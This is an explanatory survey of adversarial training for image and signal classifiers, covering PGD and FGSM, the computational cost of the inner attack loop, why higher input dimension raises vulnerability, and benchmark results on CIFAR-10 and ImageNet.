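# The cost of adversarial training on high-dimensional inputs, and the methods proposed to reduce or avoid it

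## How adversarial training works and what it costs

Adversarial training is a way of training a neural network so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Before each weight update, an attack algorithm searches for a harmful change to every example in the current batch, and the network then learns from the altered examples. Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have survived a decade of attempts to break them. However, repeating the search at every update takes a lot of computation. Researchers have looked for less demanding substitutes for almost a decade, partly because they expect the computation to become prohibitive for large images and long signals.

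### Adversarial examples, budgets and accuracy

A classifier learns by gradient descent. A forward pass through the network gives a prediction and a loss, a number that is high when the prediction is wrong. A backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and gradient descent moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The same backward pass can give the derivative of the loss with respect to the input values. This input gradient shows how to change the input, with the network held fixed, to increase the loss.

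An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the idea to theoretical work from 1988 and attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found that gradient-based optimisation produces such inputs for neural networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed an image classifier's answer by moving each input value by only 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record.

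The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small colour photographs. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so its input dimension d is 3,072. The usual budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets every value move by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. Changing all 3,072 values by the full amount gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, so the size of a budget is hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

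Clean accuracy is accuracy on unchanged inputs, and robust accuracy is accuracy under a stated attack and budget. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack at 8/255, while an adversarially trained network of similar design had 87.25% and 45.84%. Adversarial training therefore lowers clean accuracy as well as adding training time, and in this case the network still misclassifies more than half of the images under attack.

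Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one CIFAR-10 network at a fixed perturbation budget and measured 56.1% accuracy against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the best possible attack, and a weak attack can make a poor defence look good.

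### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training data. Mądry and colleagues put the worst loss within the budget in its place:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big(\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big)$$

Here θ denotes the weights, x an example, y its correct label, δ the change to the input and L the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss with the weights fixed. The outer minimisation is training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change. If the inner maximum were small at every input, no allowed change could fool the network.

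For a deep network nobody has a practical way to solve the inner problem exactly, since the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the solution by climbing:

1. Start at a random δ, with each value drawn between −ε and ε.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass at x + δ to get the input gradient. Move each value of δ by a fixed step size α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
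3. Project back into the budget. In the ℓ∞ norm this means clipping: any value above ε becomes ε, and any value below −ε becomes −ε.
4. Repeat the gradient step and the projection until K steps are complete.

After the last step, the training algorithm treats δ as a constant and updates the weights on x + δ. The K-step attack inside each weight update is called the inner loop. In *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025) follow what they call standard practice for images and set ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and K = 10. Ten steps of 2/255 total 20/255, enough to move a value from one edge of its allowed range to the other.

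PGD uses only the sign of the gradient because the ℓ∞ constraint limits the change to each input value separately. Changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so even a value with a small gradient is worth changing by the full amount allowed.

The evidence that a short local search can stand in for finding the true maximum is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different local maxima, often far apart, but the loss values there were tightly clustered. From this they conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients will not find inputs with much higher loss than those PGD finds. They allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist, and their argument applies only to attackers who use gradients.

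Updating the weights at the attacked input also needs a justification, because the attack depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the update when the attack reaches an exact inner maximum, because the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights then gives a descent direction for the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions don't hold for real networks, since common activation functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

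### One step by hand

An attack on a linear classifier with three input features can be worked out by hand. The classifier's score is w·x + b, and it predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. Let w = (2, −3, 1) and b = 0, and let the input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) belong to the positive class. The score is 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 = 0.4, so the prediction is correct. The loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), is 0.513. The attack uses ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05.

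Suppose the random start is δ = (0.02, 0.07, −0.05), which lowers the score to 0.18. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −0.455 × w, or (−0.91, 1.37, −0.46), so its signs are (−, +, −). A step of 0.05 along these signs gives (−0.03, 0.12, −0.10). The second value is now over the budget, and the projection clips it to 0.10. The new score is 0.4 − 0.06 − 0.30 − 0.10 = −0.06, and the classifier is now wrong. Two further steps complete the climb:

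| Point | δ | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | (0, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.513 |
| Random start | (0.02, 0.07, −0.05) | 0.18 | 0.607 |
| After step 1 | (−0.03, 0.10, −0.10) | −0.06 | 0.724 |
| After step 2 | (−0.08, 0.10, −0.10) | −0.16 | 0.776 |
| After step 3 | (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | −0.20 | 0.798 |

More steps would change nothing, because every value now sits at its limit.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single full-size step from the clean input: δ = ε · sign(input gradient). Here that gives (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1), the same corner as before. FGSM is PGD with K = 1, α = ε and no random start. For a linear classifier it is exact, because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere. A linear classifier can also be trained without running an attack. The worst allowed change lowers the score of a positive example by ε times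 the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and a training program can put that number directly into the loss.

A deep network's loss is nonlinear in its input, so the gradient at the clean input may point the wrong way a short distance away. PGD therefore recomputes the gradient after each step. How much the extra gradients improve the attack depends on how far the loss departs from linear within the perturbation budget.

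### Why one step gave way to many

The first experiments with training on adversarial examples used a slow general-purpose optimiser to find them. FGSM was fast enough to produce new ones at every update. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, giving equal weight to the loss on clean examples and the loss on FGSM examples. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the test used the same kind of one-step attack as the training.

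*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and tested the result against both one-step and iterated attacks. The one-step attack pushed each image towards the class the network rated least likely. With perturbations of up to 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, training on such examples raised accuracy against that attack from 27.2% to 74.5%. The gain almost disappeared against an iterated version of the same attack, where the trained network scored 3.0% and an ordinary network 1.8%.

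They also traced some of the inflated scores to an effect they called label leaking, in which networks trained on FGSM examples sometimes did better on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and a single step changes the image so predictably that a network can learn to recognise the label from the change.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated attacks. They found that it took a lot of computation and brought no benefit, and they suggested that much larger models might be necessary. A year later, Mądry and colleagues did get a benefit, using 40 attack steps on MNIST and seven on CIFAR-10. The two groups used different datasets, and Kurakin and colleagues attacked half of each batch, whereas Mądry and colleagues attacked all of it. Neither paper isolates the cause of the different results, but network size is plausibly part of it.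 Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could collapse into predicting the same class for every input, and their best CIFAR-10 results came from a network with layers ten times as wide as the standard one.

They also confirmed experimentally that FGSM training gives no resistance to PGD at large perturbation budgets. At small budgets, they found the loss close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD produce nearly the same examples. PGD training became the reference method because of this evidence, although it counted against only one single-step method. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) later argued in *Fast is better than free* that one step can be enough if it starts from a random point. Such training can still collapse suddenly, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting.

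### Counting the passes

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the whole network, and the weight update needs another pair. Ordinary training needs only the pair for the weight update, so adversarial training with K steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, gives the same count for K = 10, with eleven forward and eleven backward passes per batch. Some authors, including Wong and colleagues, write "K times" because they leave out the passes for the weight update.

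Training time grows roughly in line with the number of passes. Shafahi and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. Ordinary training took 811 minutes. Adversarial training took 2.5 times as long with K = 2 (2,053 minutes) and 6.4 times as long with K = 7 (5,157 minutes), compared with the 3 and 8 times predicted by counting passes. A likely reason for the difference is that an attack step needs derivatives for the input but not for the weights, which saves part of each backward pass.

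More hardware gives only a limited speedup. Extra processors can split up the examples in a batch, which makes each pass faster, and can run attacks from several random starts in parallel. But the eleven passes must still run one after another, because each attack step computes its gradient at the point the previous step reached.

Peak memory in adversarial training stays close to that of ordinary training. A backward pass needs the activations, the intermediate values that the forward pass produced in every layer. Once an attack step has computed its input gradient, it can discard them and keep only δ, which is the size of the input, so the next step can reuse the same memory. *SORA* lists the same memory scaling with batch size for ordinary training, for K = 2 and for K = 10. The saving depends on treating the finished δ as a constant. An algorithm that traced the weight gradient back through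 the attack would have to store or recompute the activations of all K steps.

Adversarial training multiplies the compute needed for ordinary training by K + 1, but that base amount varies. Robust networks often need to be larger, which raises it. Better learning-rate schedules and lower-precision arithmetic reduce it. Wong and colleagues used both to train a CIFAR-10 network with seven PGD steps in 69 minutes. They put the original method at about 80 hours, though with a different architecture. Ordinary training on ImageNet already takes a lot of compute, and Shafahi and colleagues note that two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on it.

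Reducing the number of passes through the network does not always reduce training time by as much. Ye and colleagues ran PGD on only a quarter of each batch, choosing mostly examples close to the boundary between classes. This should cut the number of passes to roughly a third, but training time on CIFAR-10 fell by only 22%, from 256 minutes to 199. Accuracy under a 40-step attack was 40.25%, compared with 38.02% when they attacked every example, so attacking fewer examples did no visible harm in that test.

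The inner loop accounts for nearly all of the added time, so the faster methods all reduce the work done there. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) sorts most of them by what they cut. Some reuse gradients or perturbations across updates. Others reduce K, usually to one, and then correct the instability this causes. A third group drops the search and penalises the network for being too sensitive near each training example. These choices reflect a disagreement about which part of the search makes a network robust: a close approach to the worst case, fresh gradients at every step, the freedom to change every input value, or just some measure of how steeply the loss rises nearby.

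## Why larger inputs make adversarial training harder

Adversarial training needs many passes through a network, and each pass takes more computation when the input is larger. A larger input may also make robustness itself harder to achieve. Small changes spread over many input values add up, a robust network may need more data and parameters, and in high-dimensional spaces most inputs may lie close to one that the network misclassifies. These effects are harder to quantify than the added computation per pass, and researchers have measured them as vulnerability to attack far more often than as training time.

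### Cost per pass and number of passes

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of its input, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of positions. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, has d = 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The same stack of convolutions needs about 49 times as much computation per pass and as much memory for activations. A transformer with full attention cuts the image into patches and compares every patch with every other. If the patch size stays fixed, the larger image has 49 times as many patches and requires about 2,400 times as many comparisons, although computation in the other parts of the transformer grows only linearly with the number of patches. Designers usually offset some of this growth by shrinking the image in the early layers or by using larger patches.

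The multiplier K + 1 does not depend on d. An ℓ∞ step moves all input values at once, so going from the centre of the budget to its edge takes ε/α steps. At the usual settings, this is four steps whether the input has three thousand values or three hundred thousand. The number of steps also stays the same for an ℓ2 attack if the step length grows with the budget, but a larger budget with the same step length requires more steps.

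The same multiplier is easier to accept when ordinary training takes an hour than when it takes two days. K would have to rise with d only if the loss became more curved within the perturbation budget.

### Why small changes add up

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, explain the effect of dimension with a single output neuron connected to all d input values. Training usually starts from random weights with variance 1/d. This choice keeps the output at a typical size of about 1 when the inputs have variance 1, because the output is a sum of d terms. A typical weight then has size 1/√d. As with the three-feature classifier earlier, the worst ℓ∞ attack moves the output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

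$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| \;\approx\; \varepsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \;=\; \varepsilon\sqrt{d}.$$

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and move the output by only about ε, whatever the dimension. The attacker can move it √d times as far by choosing the sign of each change.

The table applies the formula to three inputs, with ε = 0.01. The last is an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, with twelve voltage traces (leads) sampled 500 times a second for 48 seconds.

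| Input | d | Size relative to CIFAR-10 | Output change, ε√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 224-pixel colour image | 150,528 | 49 | 3.9 |
| 48-second, 12-lead electrocardiogram | 288,000 | 94 | 5.4 |

The output has a typical size of about 1, so the attack shifts it by roughly half that amount for the small image and by much more than that for the two larger inputs. (For normally distributed weights, the average absolute weight is 0.8/√d, which lowers all three figures by a fifth.) Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that the shift would grow in proportion to d, because they overlooked that designers make weights smaller when a neuron has more inputs.

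Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that deep networks behave the same way at the start of training. The gradient of an output with respect to one input value is a sum over all the paths between them, where each path contributes the product of its weights. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron, and the usual activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, blocks about half of the paths at each layer. The layer sizes cancel in the sum, so the expected squared gradient is 1/d for each input value, whatever the network's depth or width. The proof covers fully connected and convolutional networks. It does not cover residual connections, the shortcuts around layers that most modern networks have, though Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principle to apply.

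How much an attack's damage grows with the input dimension d depends on how its budget scales. The gradient has d coordinates, each with a square of about 1/d, so its ℓ2 norm stays constant as d grows. An attack with a fixed ℓ2 budget therefore does about the same damage at every input size. But changing every pixel by ε produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d, so if the change per pixel is held constant, the ℓ2 budget and the damage both grow with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues defend this scaling because it keeps the ratio between image and perturbation constant, which should roughly match what a person can notice.

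A change that moves the output so far might also change the correct answer, in which case the network would be right to respond. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, excluded that possibility for linear classifiers. They compared a learned classifier with the true one and allowed only changes that leave the true score exactly where it was. Consider random Gaussian inputs, an ℓ2 budget equal to a fraction ε of the input's typical length, and a learned classifier whose weights differ from the true ones by random noise. For large d, the probability that a permitted change flips the learned classifier's answer is then approximately

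$$2\Phi\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{1-m^2}\right)-1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m is the correlation between the learned and the true weights. With m = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 19% for a CIFAR-10 image, 91% for the 224-pixel image and 98% for the electrocardiogram. The probability approaches one as d grows unless the two sets of weights match perfectly. Classifiers that use only a few of their inputs may escape this.

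### Tests on resized images

The √d proof applies to networks before training, and training changes the weights. To test whether the growth persists after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. Copying adds no information, so the classification task stays the same. They trained separate convolutional networks for each size, all with the same number of parameters, and spread the filters out so they covered the same part of the picture. After ordinary training, clean accuracy was the same at every size. The ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, which determines the damage from a small ℓ∞ attack, grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it.

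They then trained against PGD at a range of strengths. Stronger training reduced the growth until it disappeared, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall. When they plotted clean accuracy against vulnerability, the curves for the four image sizes overlapped. A 256-pixel network could reach about the same clean accuracy and vulnerability as a 32-pixel network, as if PGD training had made it shrink the images back to their original size.

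Real high-resolution photographs contain detail that images enlarged by copying pixels lack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore collected about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, at 256 pixels per side, and made smaller versions of them. Vulnerability again increased with image size. But PGD training achieved much better combinations of accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the smaller versions, so shrinking the images before classifying them would have discarded useful information.

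These results come from very small budgets. The test attack could change each value by up to 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of the usual 8/255. Even at this size, the loss was not quite linear. On the 256-pixel images, the gradient at a clean image was on average only half as large as the gradients around it. The paper suggests this is one reason training on iterated attacks works better than training on single steps. At 8/255 the loss can depart much further from linear, and the experiments do not show whether the curves for different image sizes would still overlap.

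In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized three collections of small images by interpolation and trained networks on them with standard training. Under most of their attacks, robustness rose with image size and then fell. They attribute the weak results at the smallest sizes to overfitting, since clean accuracy dropped there too. Unlike copying pixels, shrinking an image removes information, so their result is compatible with √d growth once images are large enough to classify well.

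The choice of layers can weaken the effect. Average-pooling layers dampen the gradient by averaging neighbouring values. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that networks with these layers were more robust than similar networks without them, at nearly equal accuracy, but the gain was smaller than their theory predicted.

### More data and more parameters

Training on attacked examples does not guarantee robustness on new ones. In the enlarged CIFAR-10 experiments, the input gradients at training images shrank during training and became independent of image size, even without PGD, whereas those at test images grew, in proportion to √d.

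Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. In their model, an example with label y = +1 or −1 consists of y times a fixed vector θ plus Gaussian noise in every value. Suppose the values of θ have size about 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ. The rough argument goes as follows:

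1. A single training example, multiplied by its label, is a noisy copy of θ. It can serve as the weights of a linear classifier.
2. On a new example, the signal adds up to about d, since each of the d values contributes about 1. The noise partly cancels and contributes about σ²√d. The classifier is therefore accurate as long as σ is somewhat below d^(1/4).
3. Near that limit the weights are mostly noise, with typical size σ. An ℓ∞ attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or about εdσ. This exceeds the signal as soon as ε is larger than 1/σ.
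4. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the weights to σ/√n. Bringing it down to the size of the signal takes about σ² examples, which is about √d.

In the Gaussian model, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, while robustness needs on the order of √d examples for inputs with d values. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, also gives this figure. Going from CIFAR-10 to 224×224 images multiplies √d by seven. If the rule carried over to photographs, a training run would need seven times as many examples, each taking 49 times as much computation to process, or about 340 times the computation before counting any attack steps. The rule probably carries over only in part, because each value in the Gaussian model has independent noise and adds new evidence, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph largely repeat each other.

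More training data may improve robustness even without adversarial training, though the evidence is weak. Sun and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way on varying numbers of images, including artificially generated ones. As the number of images grew, robustness first fell and then rose until nearly all attacks failed. However, the input gradients also shrank towards zero as the networks became extremely confident, and gradient-based attacks can fail when gradients vanish, even if adversarial examples still exist. They argue that the robustness was real, but they did not use gradient-free attacks to rule out vanishing gradients as the explanation.

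Robustness may require larger networks as well. The Lipschitz constant of a function is a bound on how much its output can change per unit change of its input, so a network with a small Lipschitz constant resists small perturbations. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks with p parameters that fit n noisy training examples more closely than the noise should allow. Up to logarithmic factors, they proved that

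$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where η measures how far the fit goes below the noise level. Fitting n examples normally takes about n parameters. Fitting them with a Lipschitz constant that stays bounded takes about nd, or d times as many. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million. For ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs at 224 pixels it is about 190 billion.

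These counts do not give the exact size a real network needs, because the bound leaves out constant factors, and a network of the required size may still not be robust. The bound also concerns networks that are smooth everywhere in the input space, while a robust classifier needs to be smooth only near real inputs. The factor d comes from assuming isoperimetry, which roughly means that the data spread out like a high-dimensional Gaussian. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption. For arbitrary bounded data, one of its lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant is of order n^(1/d), as *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarises it. With CIFAR-10's n and d, this expression equals 1.004, so it puts almost no constraint on a network. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes the concentration assumption in another way, and also allows several outputs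 and dependent samples. The capacity an image collection requires therefore depends on how its images are distributed, not only on how many pixels they have.

### Geometry and the distance to a mistake

According to several theorems, adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions, no matter how the network is trained. These theorems rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any region that fills at least half of the space.

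Suppose that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel makes a classifier wrong on 1% of the noisy copies of an image. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains, a half-space has the fewest noisy copies near it of all regions with the same probability. A half-space with probability 1% begins 2.33σ from the centre of the noise, so at least half of the noisy copies must lie within 2.33σ of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. The noise itself has a length of about σ√d, which is 55σ for a CIFAR-10 image and 388σ for a 224-pixel image. The distance of 2.33σ is about 1/24 of that length in the first case and 1/167 in the second.

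In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the effect with artificial data. The task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1.0 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. Measuring a point's distance from the centre solves it perfectly and robustly, but they trained several networks that classified almost every random point correctly while most points lay close to a misclassified one. They showed that even a small error rate must produce this pattern when the dimension is high.

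An almost perfect classifier would avoid the problem, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a method that yields a nearly perfect robust one for the spheres from a modest amount of data. Standard networks, however, became extremely difficult to train robustly on them as d grew, so the obstacle on this task is the learning method.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, removed the need for errors on clean inputs. They considered inputs in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1, and any classifier that assigns less than half of the cube to a given class. Let U be the highest value of that class's probability density. A random member of the class is then either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of an input that the classifier assigns to another class, with probability at least

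$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, U is 10, and the bound for ε = 1 is 93%. The dimension does not appear in the formula, but it determines how much a distance of 1 changes each pixel value. Spread over a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 1 is an average change of 4.6 on the 0–255 scale. Spread over a 224-pixel image, it is 0.7, less than the smallest step an 8-bit file can record. Most adversarial training uses ℓ∞ budgets, for which the corresponding bound on the cube becomes uninformative in high dimensions.

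Natural images are far from evenly spread over the cube. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues objected that pixels become more strongly correlated as resolution rises, so extra resolution should make classification easier. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) formalized this objection by proving that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class occupies a small enough region and the regions are far enough apart.

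### The 2026 resolution study

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory's assumptions and then attacked real classifiers at several resolutions. It used three datasets: VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes; Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes; and ResynthDB, with 17,411 artificial images that the classifier must attribute to one of ten image generators.

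To measure how tightly each class clusters, they fitted a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. The volume of the box shrank at least exponentially with dimension. They express it as e^(−λn), where n is the number of input values. For the average VegSeed class, λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels per side to 2.91 at 96. The density U in the cube theorem is then at least e^(λn), which makes the bound meaningless for small perturbations. At λ = 0.80, the theorem would begin to constrain a classifier only once the average change per pixel reached about half the pixel range. The volume estimates are rough, because they had to generate at least 30,000 altered copies per class from a few hundred originals. But a change of half the pixel range is so far from a small perturbation that a better estimate would be unlikely to close the gap. A robust classifier also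 requires the classes to be far enough apart, which nobody has measured.

For the attacks, they reduced every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks, covering every combination of three datasets, four resolutions, four network designs and four treatments: ordinary training, adversarial training, and two defences that clean the input by JPEG compression or denoising. For each network, they recorded the mean squared error (MSE) that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. MSE is the average squared change per input value. The table shows the most robust network for each dataset at the lowest and highest resolution. The ℓ2 lengths follow from ε² = n · MSE.

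| Dataset | MSE at 64 pixels | MSE at 400 pixels | Reduction | ℓ2 length at 64 | ℓ2 length at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 23-fold | 0.93 | 1.2 |

As resolution rose, attacks became much easier as measured by mean squared error, even though the assumptions behind the inevitability theorems did not hold. Attacks aimed at one particular wrong class followed the same trend.

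The ℓ2 columns show the opposite trend for the most robust networks, which needed a longer perturbation at 400 pixels than at 64. Holding MSE fixed lets the ℓ2 budget grow with √n, by a factor of 6.25 between these two sizes. If networks had the same ℓ2 sensitivity at every resolution, as the √d argument predicts for untrained networks, the required MSE would fall 39-fold. For the most robust networks it fell by less. Some other networks became easier to attack by the ℓ2 measure too. The adversarially trained MobileNet on ResynthDB needed an ℓ2 length of 0.93 at 64 pixels and 0.32 at 400. MSE is arguably the better guide to what a person would notice in a picture, but the claim that larger images are easier to attack depends on choosing it.

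One network design passes each image through a frozen, pretrained encoder that first resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels, so the network itself has the same input dimension at all four resolutions. Its required MSE on Food-30 still fell about 6.5-fold as resolution increased, which a growing first layer cannot explain. A larger image also lets the attacker make finer changes, which may partly explain the decline. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much is due to geometry, to the data and to the networks themselves.

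### Does adversarial training cancel the effect?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) also found the decline in adversarially trained networks, whereas Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that strong PGD training made the trade-off independent of image size. Differences in training make these results easier to reconcile. In the 2026 study, the training attack had practically no budget limit, took up to 200 small steps and stopped as soon as the network made a mistake. The networks were therefore trained on examples just across the decision boundary, whereas standard PGD training uses the worst change within a fixed budget. The 2026 study also reports only one training setting, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues varied the training strength and compared whole curves. Despite the decline, adversarial training still produced the most robust network in 11 of the 2026 study's 12 combinations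 of dataset and resolution.

There is good evidence that, at a fixed change per pixel, models are more vulnerable on larger images when training does little to counter this. Strong PGD training can offset the added vulnerability at very small perturbation budgets, but it is an open question whether it can do so at 8/255 on real high-resolution photographs.

Neither study reports training times by input size. Overlapping trade-off curves show that a robust network of a given quality exists at each size, but not how many attack steps, epochs or training examples it takes to find one. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites theoretical work by Bubeck and colleagues on cases where robust training takes more computation than ordinary training, but these cases do not show how computation grows with input size for photographs.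 A direct test would train networks on the same pictures at several resolutions until each reached the same robust accuracy under the same per-pixel budget, and record the total computation. Until someone runs that test, the only part of the growth that researchers can calculate in advance is the computation for a pass, multiplied by K + 1.

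## The case for paying for the full search

The two main reasons to keep using multi-step adversarial training are that it has withstood attacks that defeated many less computationally demanding defences, and that it keeps improving as researchers add data, parameters and computation. It can also require less computation than the K + 1 multiplier suggests, because researchers can reserve the long search for the final phase of training or for the examples that benefit most.

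### Results under stronger attacks

The best check on a claim of robustness is an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests its entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and reports a lower accuracy if a stronger attack has produced one. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 table for the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 listed 98 defences.

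Despite years of better attacks, the measured accuracy under attack of Mądry and colleagues' method has fallen by less than two points, from 45.8% in 2017 to 44.04% on RobustBench. Several defences that tried to avoid PGD training did much worse. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks* and *ClusTR*, both from 2020, score 0.26% and 0.00%. A third defence, which passes on only the strongest activations in each layer, scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a more persistent attack.

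The table is weaker evidence for using many steps. Three faster versions of adversarial training, which reuse gradients or take a single step, score between 41% and 45%, about the same as Mądry and colleagues' result. Some kind of search seems to matter, but a long one has no clear advantage at this level of robustness. The argument for a long search depends more on its results at larger scale.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues used ten attack steps and achieved the highest CIFAR-10 entry, at 73.71%. Another group added an operation called MeanSparse to the finished network and reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack lowered that to 73.10%, below the original network's score.

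Every network in the top ten was trained on synthetic images from a generative model or builds on a network that was. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) raises the question of whether synthetic images that closely resemble the test images give these networks an unfair advantage.

### The first ImageNet runs

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow used PGD to train on ImageNet, where Kurakin and colleagues had tried training on iterated attacks two years earlier without success. The 2018 team spread each batch of 1,600 images over 50 workers, with three more in reserve. Their method also encouraged the network to give similar outputs for an image and its attacked copy. The network reached 27.9% accuracy against a ten-step attack, though other researchers soon disputed its robustness.

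Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, used much more computation for the search. They took 30 search steps at every update and let each pixel change by up to 16 on a 256-level scale. Training on 128 V100 graphics processors took 38 hours for a 101-layer network and 52 hours for a 152-layer one, or about 4,900 and 6,700 processor-hours.

The two networks scored 49.7% and 52.5% against ten attack steps. The larger one still scored 39.2% against 2,000 steps, and its accuracy fell little over the second thousand. Adding layers that smooth the network's internal features raised this to 42.6%. Without those layers, adversarial training lowered the larger network's clean accuracy from 78.91% to 62.32%. These robust accuracies are not comparable with AutoAttack results, because each test attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, which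 is harder than producing any wrong class.

The method also did well against attackers who could not inspect the network. In a 2018 competition, each defence faced 48 attacks, and an image counted as correct only if the defence classified all of its attacked versions correctly. The winning entry, built on the method of Xie and colleagues, scored 50.6%. The runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other entry was below 10%.

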